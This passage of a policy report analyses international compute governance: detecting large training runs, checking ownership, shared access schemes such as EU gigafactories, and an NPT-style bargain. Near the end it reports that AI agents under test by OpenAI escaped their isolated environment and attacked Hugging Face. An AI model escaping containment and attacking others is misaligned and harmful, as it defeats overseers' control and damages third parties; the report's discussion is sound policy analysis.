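| 10²⁷ FLOP | 1,313 | 267 |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 131 | 2,649 |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 13 | 24,112 |

The chips in this calculation run for two years and use faster 8-bit arithmetic, so the 10²⁶ run needs only about 2,100 of them. For comparison, the US workplace safety agency makes about 30,000 inspections a year. Parshall assumes that inspectors find the chips on every visit to a hidden site. If they missed the chips half the time, the two larger runs would require about twice as many visits.

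Parshall is more optimistic than Koopmanschap and Barten about finding small sites, mainly because Parshall considers inspectors working in their own country, with meter readings they trust and the power to enter buildings. American inspectors in China would have neither unless the Chinese government cooperated, and Chinese inspectors in the United States would need the American government's cooperation too.

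Better algorithms make all these methods less effective over time. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the compute needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, it falls to a tenth in just over two years. An ability that takes 45 megawatts and 90 days today would then take 4.5 megawatts over the same 90 days, and satellites might no longer reveal the data centre. Regulators would have to lower the threshold from 10²⁶ FLOP to cover such a run, and then search for much smaller sites.

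### Checking who owns and controls compute

Checking limits on concentration requires different evidence. Suppose a treaty allowed each company at most 15 percent of the world's compute, and a company that owned 14 percent rented exclusive use of another 5 percent for ten years. Every chip could be at its registered address and doing permitted work, but only the rental contract would show that one company controlled 19 percent.

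Public estimates can't settle such a case. Epoch AI warns against using its figures to work out what a company owns in the financial sense. Some data centres belong partly to outside investors, through joint ventures or companies created to hold a single asset. Others are security for loans, so a lender might take them over if the borrower stopped paying.

A regulator would therefore need audited statements of who ultimately owns each large data centre, who may use its chips, for how long and with what priority. Company accounts contain some of this, because accounting standards generally require a company to report a contract as a lease if it gives the company control of particular equipment. But accounts usually give sums of money rather than numbers of chips, and a contract for cloud services may not count as a lease.

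Two of the export checks that Avellar and Grunewald describe could help. Sellers can search corporate filings for hidden links between a buyer and a restricted company, and auditors could check how much capacity a cloud company has provided to each customer. Avellar and Grunewald rate both as moderately effective. The capacity audits would be new to export enforcement.

Financial audits would expose prices, expansion plans and customers' names, which competitors would like to know. A regulator could keep the contracts confidential and publish only each company's total. Auditing is an established profession, and competition authorities already demand contracts in their investigations. Getting documents from a holding company in a country outside the agreement would be harder.

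## Could countries share access to compute?

Governments can widen access to compute by paying for time on existing clouds, building data centres that they own alone or together, or persuading another country to guarantee them supply. Any of these could help a researcher at a university in Nairobi who has no compute today, whereas capping each company's share of the world's compute at 15 percent would not give the university any chips. The three options differ in how well they protect the researcher if a foreign government or company later wants to cut off the service.

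### Credits, ownership and guarantees

Governments can subsidise access to compute by giving researchers, start-ups or public agencies credits to spend with a cloud company. This is the quickest remedy because the data centres already exist. Digital Watch's *Smart Regulation Rightsizing Governance for the AI Revolution* (2026), an account of a panel at India's AI summit, mentions such credits as an option for developing countries, along with shared clusters of GPUs. Rajesh Nambiar, president of the Indian software association Nasscom, told the panel that these countries struggle with the cost of compute as well as its scarcity. Chips cost about the same everywhere, but a laboratory in a poor country has a much smaller budget.

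Credits spread the use of compute without reducing dependence. If Kenya bought $100 million of credits from Amazon, Amazon would still own the chips, and the U.S. government could still order it to stop the service. Kenya would also add to a hyperscaler's revenue. India avoids part of this problem by paying up to 40 percent of the bill when approved users rent GPUs, mostly from Indian companies.

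Public ownership gives governments control of the machines. The EU and about ten countries paid for LUMI, a supercomputer in Finland, and share its computing time. If an American cloud company withdrew from Europe, LUMI would keep running. But its AI processors come from the American company AMD, so replacing them still requires a foreign supplier.

A country could guarantee another's supply by reserving hours in its data centres, allocating it chips each year or promising long notice before any cut-off. Such a guarantee depends on the supplying country keeping its word in a crisis. In 2021 COVAX, the international programme that bought COVID-19 vaccines for poorer countries, had contracts with a large Indian manufacturer. When infections surged in India, the government restricted exports and COVAX's deliveries fell months behind. A severe chip shortage could similarly lead governments to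 hold back chips or computing time they had promised to other countries.

| Remedy | Who runs the machines | What a foreign government could still stop | Effect on dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credits for a foreign cloud | The cloud company | All use, at once | None, or an increase |
| Public or joint data centre | Its owners or their contractor | New chips, spare parts and software updates | Less reliance on cloud companies, almost as much on chipmakers |
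| Guaranteed foreign supply | A foreign operator | All use, if it breaks the promise | Less, as long as the promise holds |

### A joint frontier project

Middle powers are states with economic or diplomatic weight that do not lead in AI, such as France, India, Canada and South Korea. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry et al., 2025) proposes that such countries build frontier models together. Its 29 contributors, who include Yoshua Bengio, call them "AI bridge powers" and leave the membership open. They argue that these countries must otherwise either rely on American or Chinese models, whose suppliers could restrict access or demand worse terms, or use less AI and fall behind economically and militarily.

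Ten countries can save a great deal by pooling compute to train one model instead of ten, because training a model costs the same however many people later use it. The cost of running the model grows with the number of users, and each country can pay for its own use.

| Projected cost | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One leading training run | $0.5 billion | $1.1 billion | $2.8 billion | $6.6 billion |
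| One leading computing cluster | $3 billion | $5.7 billion | $10.8 billion | $20.6 billion |

Abecassis and colleagues project costs from estimates for xAI's Grok models, assuming that training runs keep growing 2.4-fold a year and clusters 1.9-fold. If ten countries split the 2028 cluster equally, each would pay about $2 billion. Many middle powers could afford that once, but staying at the frontier requires several training runs, many failed experiments and soon another cluster. The figures also leave out researchers' pay. At Anthropic's recent spending rate of nearly $10 billion a quarter, the full price of the 2028 cluster would cover a little over six months.

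The evidence that the project could compete is mixed. Of the 100 most-cited researchers in machine learning, 87 either come from or work in a country other than the United States and China. But that number includes anyone who grew up in Canada or India and has worked in California for twenty years, so it shows how many people the project could try to recruit rather than how many would come. DeepSeek and the French company Mistral offer better evidence, because they came fairly close to the leading models while spending less. However, neither overtook those models, and it usually costs less to follow other developers than to lead.

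The project might do better by specialising than by trying to outspend the big companies. Abecassis and colleagues want it to pursue new methods and unusually reliable models, and they think a public mission would attract researchers who distrust those companies. Hospitals and other cautious customers might prefer the more reliable models, although the big companies can sell reliability too.

Open-weight models are a much cheaper alternative to a joint project. According to the blueprint, some of them trail the best closed models by only three months in certain abilities, though the usual gap is more than six months. Abecassis and colleagues object that licences can forbid military or commercial uses and that governments may stop developers from publishing the most capable models. Such a ban would mainly affect future models, because a country can keep running a model it has already downloaded.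 The case for a joint project is therefore strongest if open-weight releases stop or fall much further behind.

Abecassis and colleagues suggest a few core research sites, with data centres spread more widely. Member governments would oversee appointed managers, who could make everyday decisions without waiting for consensus. Countries could contribute money, chips, data or staff, and their rights to use the resulting model could depend on how much they gave. The founders would decide whether to license the model, run it centrally or publish it.

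Even with good managers, governments would have to agree on who hosts the core sites and who pays when costs rise. The fusion reactor ITER, one of the blueprint's precedents, shows how long that can take. Its seven partners signed their agreement in 2006 and hoped to start the reactor in 2016, but now expect research operations to begin in 2034. An AI project with a tenth of that delay would miss at least one generation of models. Abecassis and colleagues acknowledge that their precedents would need major changes to keep pace with AI.

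They also acknowledge that the project would run on American GPUs unless its members invested separately in chipmaking. The project could give its members a model that no foreign company can withdraw, but the United States could still refuse to sell them the chips to train its successor.

### The EU's gigafactories

The blueprint counted on five European "gigafactories", data centres with more than 100,000 AI chips each, by 2027. The EU had announced them in February 2025. By June it had received 76 expressions of interest from 16 countries, according to Digital Watch's *Europe prepares formal call for AI Gigafactory projects*. The Stargate data centre in Abilene received its first Nvidia chips that same month. Phillips-Robins and colleagues report that Abilene was running about 100,000 newer Nvidia chips by December, but that construction had not started on any gigafactory by June 2026.

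The formal call for bids opened on 30 July 2026 and covers up to seven sites in two sizes. Agence Europe gives the terms for the smaller size, and CDE Almería's *EU launches AI Gigafactories call to boost Europe's computing capacity* gives those for the larger.

| | Smaller size | Larger size |
|---|---|---|
| Number of sites | Up to 4 | Up to 3 |
| Advanced processors, first phase | At least 25,000 | Up to 50,000 |
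| Advanced processors, second phase | At least 75,000 | At least 100,000 |
| EU money per site, first phase | Up to €100 million | Up to €200 million |
| EU money per site, second phase | Up to €400 million more | Up to €800 million more |
| Deadline for bids | 4 February 2027 | 3 December 2026 |

If all seven sites got the maximum, the EU would pay €5 billion. Member states must at least match that, which gives the €10 billion ($11.4 billion) total reported in Associated Press' *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories* (2026). Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026) says the EU has committed only €1 billion of its share, and the other €4 billion depends on its next long-term budget, which starts in 2028.

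Private companies finance each data centre, and governments use the public money to buy computing time once the machines work. This limits waste, because taxpayers don't pay for a data centre that never opens. The EU's share can't exceed 17 percent of the cost of the computing equipment, so its €5 billion would support about €29 billion of equipment.

It also forces the operators to find other customers. Open Future points out that hyperscalers may be among the main customers, and that the services they run in the gigafactories may be exempt from the project's sovereignty conditions. A hyperscaler such as Microsoft could therefore use much of the compute in a European gigafactory in its first years. Bidders who rely on a few big customers must have a plan with deadlines for attracting others, but it is uncertain whether European companies will want so much compute.

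The Commission moved the deadline for all bids from 12 November to 3 December after receiving none, according to Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026). The lack of bids is weak evidence of a lack of interest, since the newspaper published its report three weeks before the original deadline and companies often bid at the last moment. On 5 November the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) gave bidders for the smaller sites until February, because some member states had not finished their budget procedures.

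Some bidders were still making basic decisions about their sites in November. The Catalan government approved the sale of land for its candidate site about two weeks before the December deadline (Segre, *Aprovada la venda del sòl per a la gigafactoria d’IA*, 2026). *Five firms team up to bid for a Nordic-Baltic AI gigafactory* (Stan, 2026) describes a plan by Nokia and four other companies to link sites in Finland, Estonia, Latvia and Sweden, but the companies had not yet chosen the Swedish site. In early December the EU did not appear to have published the number of bids for the larger sites.

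Construction should begin in 2027, and Euronews' *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train AI technologies* (2026) gives mid-2028 as the target for opening. That would be about three years after Abilene received its first chips. Seven sites at their minimum final size would give Europe 600,000 more processors. If these were H100s, they would equal 3 percent of the world's compute at the end of 2025. The operators will probably install faster chips, but the rest of the world will also have bought faster chips by then.

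Those chips will probably be American. The Commission has signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to secure supplies, according to the Digital Skills and Jobs Platform's *EU AI Gigafactories call open until 12 November*. The gigafactories could make Europe less dependent on American cloud companies while leaving it almost as dependent on American chip designers.

### A coalition of democracies

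Phillips-Robins and colleagues think governments should leave most of the construction to companies. They propose a US-led "loose network" of democracies that would quickly approve one another's investors, secure critical minerals together and adopt common standards for reporting incidents. The network would not need a treaty or a shared budget. Allies could contribute sites, capital and electricity. The United States, its allies and India together generate nearly three times as much electricity as the United States alone.

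This plan could spread data centres faster than joint public projects, but it would do less to spread ownership. If Microsoft builds in Finland, Finland hosts a larger share of compute, but Microsoft also owns a larger share. Phillips-Robins and colleagues agree that a host country doesn't automatically control the models in a foreign company's data centre. They argue that it still gains influence because it can tax and inspect the facility and negotiate with a company that has already invested there.

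Some compare the influence of countries that host data centres to that of oil exporters. Even a country with less than 10% of the world's compute could hurt others by taking it offline. However, a host that shut down a foreign company's data centre would deter future investors, so it could probably do this only once.

The coalition's main weakness is that the United States would lead it. The plan would help Finland if China stopped exporting minerals, but not if Washington ordered an American company to suspend its services in Finland. Phillips-Robins and colleagues call allies' doubts about American reliability understandable, but see no substitute for American technology and capital.

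### Digital embassies

A digital embassy is a data centre abroad, or part of one, where a country's data and programs remain under that country's own law. The World Economic Forum's *AI Infrastructure in the Age of Sovereignty* (2026), written with the consultancy Bain & Company, traces the idea to Estonia. After large cyberattacks in 2007, Estonia wanted a safe copy of its essential government records outside its borders, and in 2017 it signed an agreement with Luxembourg to keep one there. Monaco made a similar agreement with Luxembourg in 2021.

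These arrangements began as backups, and some governments now want them to include compute. Bahrain has a law that lets foreign states apply their own law to approved cloud facilities on its territory. A Saudi draft law would create three types of hub, from dedicated sites under a guest country's law to shared data centres where that law covers only certain work. A host can pass such a law faster than it can negotiate treaties, but a later government could repeal it without the guest's consent.

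Suppose Kenya kept patients' files and an open-weight model in a digital embassy in Luxembourg. Under a treaty like Estonia's, Luxembourg's authorities could not simply seize the files. But if an American company ran the machines, US sanctions could still force it to stop, so Kenya would need an operator outside American jurisdiction. The World Economic Forum also recommends encryption whose keys no intermediary holds, regular tests of moving everything elsewhere, and a promise from the host not to take back capacity when its own demand surges.

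Legal protection doesn't stop physical attacks. In March 2026, Iranian strikes hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and damaged another in Bahrain. A guest country would be safer with copies in two distant host countries, but it would have to pay for both.

### What could $10 billion buy?

According to Phillips-Robins and colleagues, companies and governments are spending almost $1 trillion on data centres worldwide in 2026. An international fund of $10 billion would equal about 1 percent of that, or what the biggest American technology companies together spend in about five days. A fund of that size could therefore do almost nothing to change who owns most of the world's compute.

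A $10 billion fund could still buy a useful amount of compute. The Commission expects a gigafactory to cost at least €4–5 billion, so the fund could build about two. In the Carnegie model, a 100-megawatt data centre earns nearly $200 million a month at first, so the fund could instead rent all of it for a little over four years. At Abilene's ratio of chips to power, the rent would be roughly $3 an hour for the equivalent of one H100.

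At that price, $2 billion a year for five years would keep about 76,000 H100s running, enough to give a thousand research groups 76 each. Alternatively, each year's money would pay for nine training runs of 10²⁶ FLOP, each using about five times as much compute as GPT-4's. This is too little compute to compete with the leading companies, but enough for independent scientists to study large models or train them in languages that those companies neglect.

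Public services need much less compute. An open-weight model with 70 billion parameters performs about 140 billion operations for each token (a word or part of a word) it reads or writes. Turning a patient's file of 3,000 tokens into a summary of 300 takes about 4.6 × 10¹⁴ operations. If a country's clinics requested a million summaries in an eight-hour working day, about 160 H100s could produce them, even at a tenth of their rated speed. Renting those chips for a year would cost about $4 million. Staff, software and reliable connections to the clinics could easily cost more.

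The fund would also have some bargaining power. Kenya alone is a small customer, but a buyer with $2 billion a year to spend could ask cloud companies for free data transfers, the same terms for every member and a long notice period before any cut-off. For these demands to carry weight, the fund would have to be willing to switch providers. No contract could oblige a company to defy its own government, but a notice period might give hospitals time to move their systems.

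Buying all the chips at once could waste much of the money, because they would soon fall behind newer ones. Renting chips or buying them in stages reduces that risk. Phillips-Robins and colleagues warn against subsidising electricity for data-centre operators, who would earn enough without the subsidy. Their objection applies less to paying for a university's computing time, because the university may have no other way to get it. The fund would also have to screen applicants, since wider access can help people who want to misuse AI.

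### Who would be left out?

Pooling works best for countries that already have resources to contribute. If rights to use a joint model depended on contributions, a poor country would get little or nothing. The democratic coalition would exclude many countries because of their political systems, and the gigafactories mainly serve Europe. A group of middle powers could reduce its own dependence while the poorest countries still relied on foreign suppliers, although having three to choose from would be better for them than having two.

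The UN includes nearly every country, but governments disagreed about basic values at its first Global Dialogue in July 2026. EJIL: Talk! notes that the EU, Australia and Uruguay referred to human rights in their statements, while the Group of 77 and China, which represents developing countries, did not. Still, universal access to AI came up repeatedly, and EJIL: Talk! considers it the theme most likely to produce commitments.

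In February 2026 UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for a Global Fund on AI to provide skills, data and affordable computing power in developing countries. Its $3 billion target is about 0.3 percent of this year's spending on data centres. That would pay for many projects like the clinics' summaries, but it would not be enough to develop frontier models.

Bella Wilkinson of Chatham House, a British think tank, expects more from small groups of countries. She told the panel in India that global agreement on governing AI was "a no-go" for now, and suggested that countries with few resources pool their compute and agree on some common rules. Larger international bodies could then extend whatever worked. A joint data centre could also reserve part of its capacity for countries that can't pay. A tenth of a 100,000-chip site would be 10,000 chips, far more than most African countries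 have today, but members would have to keep that share reserved even when their own researchers were waiting to use it.

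## Do controlling use and reducing concentration conflict?

Spreading AI chips among more universities, companies and countries gives regulators more owners to watch. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) argues that compute is easier to regulate than data or algorithms because large data centres are hard to hide, whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it, chips are easy to count, and only a few companies supply them. Data and algorithms, by contrast, cost almost nothing to copy.

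Limiting dangerous uses of AI partly conflicts with limiting concentration, but the conflict is much stronger in some parts of the supply chain than in others. Control is easier when there are few suppliers, so dispersing supply can make it harder. Restricting who may buy chips or train large models can also leave the companies that already do both with fewer rivals. If both effects applied fully throughout the supply chain, a treaty would have to sacrifice one goal to the other.

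### Does control need few companies?

A 100-megawatt data centre is equally visible whether Amazon or a group of African universities owns it. If the five hyperscalers were split into ten companies, a regulator would have to deal with five more companies but would still inspect the same number of data centres.

How easily governments can find chips depends much more on the size of the buildings than on the number of owners. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, the world's 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 would need about 28 gigawatts. That is 280 data centres of 100 megawatts each, whether they have five owners or 280. The same chips would fill 28,000 one-megawatt sites, which would be much harder to find. Governments that want more owners but also want to keep track of the chips could therefore encourage several owners to share large sites.

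Keeping good records of compute use does not require concentrated ownership. Cloud companies' billing records miss the models that companies train on their own chips. Sastry and colleagues think cloud companies should not decide who gets large amounts of compute, because they profit from approving requests. A cloud company that has invested in the developer making the request has even more reason to approve it.

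Controlling use is easier when there are few chipmakers. Belfield's registry could start with reports from six companies because so few make or buy most advanced chips. Cutting off a country that breaks the rules is harder than running a registry, because every supplier has to refuse. If each supplier had a 95 percent chance of keeping to a ban, and they decided independently, three suppliers would all keep to it 86 percent of the time and ten only 60 percent. In practice governments put pressure on one another, so the decisions wouldn't be independent, and these numbers only illustrate how quickly a ban can weaken as the number of suppliers grows.

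Strict controls may lead to more chipmakers. Sastry and colleagues warn that countries without access to chips have a strong reason to build a separate supply chain, as China is trying to do. If they succeed, the original suppliers will have less power over them.

Spreading data centres across more countries also requires each country to have a regulator able to supervise them. Sastry and colleagues point out that sending chips only to countries with capable administrations would mostly exclude poorer ones. They recommend helping those countries build up their administrations, which would ease the conflict but take years.

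The advantage of having few developers may not last. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) models a future in which extra compute brings ever smaller improvements, so cheap models gradually catch up with expensive ones. Until then, a few organisations have a "governance window" in which they can learn to handle powerful models safely but can also accumulate power. Afterwards, the benefits of these models could spread widely, along with dangerous abilities such as designing biological weapons. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) concludes that neither concentration nor diffusion is automatically safe, and that much depends on whether people can challenge decisions and correct mistakes.

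### Do the rules protect large companies?

Belfield expects the cost of complying with safety rules to be a small fraction of the cost of developing a frontier model. That is plausible for the leading developers. If a safety review cost $10 million, it would add 0.9 percent to a $1.1 billion training run. A run of exactly 10²⁶ FLOP costs about $220 million at $3 an hour per H100, so the same review would add 4.5 percent. Developers below the threshold would pay nothing. Fixed costs therefore favour the largest companies, but mainly over rivals that can already spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a model.

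Keeping the threshold in the right place is difficult. If the danger comes from whichever models are the most capable at the time, regulators can raise the threshold as training runs grow, and small companies stay exempt. If it comes from a fixed ability, such as helping to design a pathogen, regulators have to lower the threshold as algorithms improve, and the rules begin to cover start-ups and universities. Controlling use then conflicts with protecting small developers, and careful drafting can only reduce the conflict. Biden's executive order, for instance, set a much lower reporting threshold of 10²³ FLOP, but only for models trained mainly on biological sequence data.

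Testing can also favour incumbents. *The LLM Mirage* (2026) warns that a central evaluation system can become a bottleneck, which helps developers with privileged access to it. A start-up that waits six months for a test slot may run out of money, while Google can work on other projects. Large developers also have an interest in how governments write such rules. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* has 19 authors, five of whom worked at OpenAI, though the paper warns that powerful companies may try to capture the regulator.

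Governments that control supply can use that control for purposes other than safety. *The Compute Hierarchy* (Ereli, 2026) applies an argument by the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman that whoever controls a hub can observe its users and cut them off. A regulator needs both powers to stop a reckless developer, but a government can also use them to pressure an ally. Ereli says that agreements on chips during Trump's Gulf tour in May 2025 came bundled with security guarantees, investment commitments and political alignment. Governments could bargain over safety certificates in the same way.

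### The nuclear bargain

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 dealt with a similar conflict by offering something to both groups of countries. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) counts the treaty and its inspectors, along with the chemical weapons ban, as the strongest precedents for binding AI rules enforced through inspections.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. The five that qualify are the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. All other parties renounce nuclear weapons and accept inspections. In return, Article IV recognises every party's right to peaceful nuclear energy "without discrimination" and promises an exchange of equipment and knowledge (UNODA, *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*). Article VI commits all parties to negotiate in good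 faith on ending the arms race and on disarmament, but sets no deadline.

People have disagreed ever since about which part matters most. Nuclear Policy 101 (2021), a set of lecture notes, traces the dispute to the negotiators' fears of both the spread of weapons to more countries and the superpowers' arms race. Spring (2006), in *Assessing "Rights" Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty*, written for the conservative Heritage Foundation, calls stopping the spread the treaty's central purpose. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) applies this view to AI and aims to keep chips in the hands of "legitimate actors". Countries without nuclear weapons tend to stress disarmament. InDepthNews supports them by citing the International Court of Justice's 1996 opinion that the negotiations required by the treaty must lead to disarmament, and the nuclear powers' "unequivocal undertaking" in 2000 to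 eliminate their arsenals.

Both sides can look at the disarmament record and feel cheated. The world had about 70,000 nuclear warheads in 1986 and has about 12,000 now, which is a large reduction but far from disarmament. The last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals expired in February 2026. Kimball writes in *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT* (2026) that the two countries have no agreed limits for the first time since 1972, and that none of the five nuclear powers can credibly claim to comply with Article VI.

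In May 2026 a conference to review the treaty ended without agreement for the third time in a row. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) reports that the five nuclear powers had worked together to remove specific disarmament commitments from the draft. But the final deadlock was mostly about Iran, and *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* (Goodman, 2026) blames it on that issue alone. The failure is therefore weak evidence that anger over disarmament is breaking the treaty. Most countries without nuclear weapons have kept their side of the bargain for more than fifty years. According to the news agency IPS, Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, says the nuclear powers are wrong to assume that this will continue if they neglect their own promise on disarmament.

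### What would the promise for chips be?

A fairly clear counterpart to Article IV would let any country that meets the safety rules buy or rent chips on the same terms as others. Stauffacher (2026), in *Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks*, argues that most countries will reject binding rules on extreme risks if the leading countries seem to be "pulling up the ladder behind them". Many developing countries think Article IV never delivered what it promised, so Stauffacher wants access to AI to be funded and to start early.

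Article VI is harder to apply to AI, because chips have many uses besides dangerous training runs and nobody wants to abolish them. The leading countries could instead accept the restraints they ask of others. The nuclear treaty requires inspections only in countries without nuclear weapons. An AI treaty with the same rule would inspect data centres in Kenya but not in Texas. Scher and colleagues reject this division in their draft treaty. Every party, including the United States and China, would promise not to "engage in or permit activities that materially advance toward ASI" (artificial superintelligence). This would restrain all parties equally but would not change who owns the chips.

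The leaders could also promise to reduce their share of the world's compute. This would be easier than disarmament, because the total is growing so fast that a country's share can fall without it giving up any chips. Countries other than the United States and China have received about 18 percent of the compute supplied since 2022. A treaty could guarantee them 30 percent of all new chips. If the total kept growing 2.6-fold a year and nobody scrapped old chips, their share would reach about 25 percent after one year and 28 percent after two. If China's share stayed at 10 percent, the American share would fall from 72 to 62 percent over those two years, but the United States would have nearly six times as much compute as at the start.

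Such a promise sets a number and a date, so other countries would know within a year whether the leaders had kept it. They could suspend inspections if the chips did not arrive, and the suppliers could suspend deliveries if inspections stopped. The United States would still have to give up part of its lead, which the Diffusion Rule was written to protect. The recipients would also need money and electricity to use their 30 percent.

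### Power in an international body

Belfield compares three kinds of frontier project: private, national, and led by the US with its allies. He ranks the allied project first on legitimacy, safety, peacefulness, avoiding rivalry and resistance to misuse of power, second to a national project on security, and last on feasibility. He trusts it mainly because several democratic governments would share the decisions. These rankings are his own judgment. A country outside the alliance would have no vote in any of the three projects.

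An agency that only counts chips and certifies countries would have much less power than a project that builds the most capable model, but it could still do harm. Ansari reports a warning that corrupt or oppressive officials could misuse a chip registry, for example to identify organisations that can run powerful models independently of the government.

A lock built into the chips could require several parties to approve a large training run, which would stop any one of them from acting alone. But Sastry and colleagues point out that this would also give each party a veto over useful research. If any three of five parties could approve a run, no single party would have a veto, but three allies could always outvote the other two.

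Sastry and colleagues would limit such powers by exempting consumer devices and small-scale compute, and by using advance controls only against harms too large to compensate afterwards. They also want a review of the thresholds at least once a year, appeals to courts, whistleblower protection and public reports. The draft treaty *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) would hold a yearly conference to adjust its thresholds and let states add their own rules. *The LLM Mirage* recommends narrow mandates and evaluators independent of commercial developers. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) proposes oversight bodies that can compel companies to hand over evidence, alongside competing public, private and open-source development. A single joint project that absorbed its rivals would remove the check that this competition provides.

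Members could also set the agency's mandate to expire unless they renewed it. The nuclear treaty similarly required its parties to decide after 25 years whether to extend it. When they extended it indefinitely in 1995, countries without nuclear weapons lost the chance to make a later renewal depend on disarmament. Regular expiry would preserve that leverage for countries without much compute, but it would also give the leading countries regular opportunities to leave.

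### Designs that combine control and access

| Design | Control of use | Effect on concentration | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duties that rise with size | Strict rules for the largest training runs | Small developers stay exempt | Control of small but dangerous models |
| Safety rules with non-discrimination | Cloud companies refuse uncertified customers | They must serve all certified ones equally | Freedom to favour partners and to refuse on suspicion |
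| Certified access | No chips for countries without adequate rules | All compliant countries can buy | Chips as a tool of foreign policy |

Stauffacher takes the first design from banking. After the 2008 financial crisis, governments agreed on stricter standards for banks whose failure would endanger the whole system, and left most other banking rules to each country. For AI, binding rules would cover models trained with at least 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ FLOP that also show exceptional abilities. These rules could miss dangerous models that are small. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins better than people can, needed less than 10²³ FLOP to train.

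Regulators judge banks partly by how hard they would be to replace, and governments could apply the same test to owners of compute. For example, a company with 2 percent of the world's compute might only have to report its chips, while one with 20 percent would also have to help customers switch to other providers. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime*, Herrera (2026) argues for considering both safety and replaceability, because a perfectly safe AI system can still run on infrastructure that its users cannot replace.

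A cloud company that must refuse unsafe customers could use safety as an excuse to refuse a competitor, a danger that non-discrimination duties address. The company would have to rent chips to any developer certified by an independent body, on the terms it gives its own partners, and a developer it turned away could appeal. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) considers concentrated power most harmful when people cannot understand a decision, negotiate, change providers or get a review. An appeal would provide that review even where changing providers is impractical. The company would still need to be able to suspend a customer immediately in an emergency, perhaps for a few days. It would also have less reason to invest in developers if it could not give them priority.

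Certified access would add a rule to Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement that suppliers could not refuse a certified country for unrelated reasons, so the United States could no longer trade chips for investment or political support. Belfield concedes that critics may call the agreement unfair, as they do the nuclear treaty, and that large buyers such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates might resent its conditions. Poor countries could also be unable to afford the chips even if they passed every inspection.

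This design also depends on chipmaking staying concentrated, because the threat to withhold chips makes countries comply. Governments could still spread the ownership of data centres widely, but they would have a reason to discourage new chipmakers outside the agreement.

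## Why do governments disagree about international rules?

On 23 September 2026, the UN Security Council held its first meeting devoted to the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. France, which chaired the Council that month, called the meeting after AI agents had broken into several organisations' computers. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, which recorded about 17,600 of their actions over five days, according to *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026).

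Most speakers agreed that such systems are dangerous but disagreed about who should control them. Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", as the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) reports. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, warned against "digital hegemony" and called AI "a shared asset for all humanity", according to The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026).

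### The American case against global rules

American officials defend their position most fully when they talk about growth. At a Pax Silica summit in June, Deputy Secretary of State Christopher Landau said that companies, not governments, had built the most advanced technology in the United States. His colleague Jacob Helberg argued that a country gains more by contributing to the next breakthrough than by rebuilding a whole supply chain at home. Prokerala's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026) reports that more than 20 countries support the American declaration on AI opportunity, which favours light regulation.

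The United States can also regulate its companies without a treaty. In June its government issued an executive order and a memorandum on AI security. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) reports that government action that month also took two of the most capable American models offline worldwide for 18 days. An American official could conclude that a treaty would give other governments vetoes while adding very little safety, but a foreign customer who lost access to both models might conclude that other governments need a say.

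Another American worry is that China would shape the rules. *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership* (Wong and Fedasiuk, 2026) describes a safety benchmark from a Chinese government think tank that tests how models handle "sensitive politics", including territorial claims. If an international standard copied that test, an American company might have to censor its model to pass. But Wong and Fedasiuk see this as a reason for the United States to join the negotiations. They argue that if it stays away, Chinese standards will spread anyway and make American models more expensive to sell abroad.

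American policy was different two years earlier. In December 2024 a British diplomat thanked the United States for its leadership on AI governance, including the first General Assembly resolution on the subject (Kariuki, in *AI presents significant opportunities to support international peace and security*). That resolution was not binding, so it doesn't show that Biden would have accepted limits on American companies.

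*White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026) calls the Trump administration and its allies "lonely" in wanting AI to accelerate without government ground rules. They are less isolated on the narrower question of who should make the rules. Russia's representative told the UN Security Council that states should decide on controls at the national level and that any dialogue must rest on consensus, according to *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (尚 and 谭, 2026), a report by the Chinese news agency Xinhua.

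### China's case for the United Nations

Fu told the Council that every country has the right to choose its own AI technology. He said that exclusive groups that make countries take sides hold back smaller countries and split the world into incompatible technical systems (Yicai's *中方呼吁推动人工智能向上向善、造福人类*, 2026). Two months later he asked governments not to define national security too broadly or put up technological barriers (People's Daily's *Humanity should use, govern emerging technologies in responsible manner*, 2026). His argument is strongest on representation, because most countries use AI that others build and the UN is the one place where nearly all of them have a seat.

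China can also point to its own laws, which regulate algorithms and training data and require labels on AI-generated content. China Daily (2026) quotes Fu as saying that too much regulation would "stifle innovation", though he also warned against giving companies free rein.

These principles suit China's interests. The technological barriers Fu criticises include American chip controls, and the open-source cooperation he recommends would help Chinese developers, whose open-weight models are among the best. The principles may still be right, but they are weak evidence of what China would give up for an agreement.

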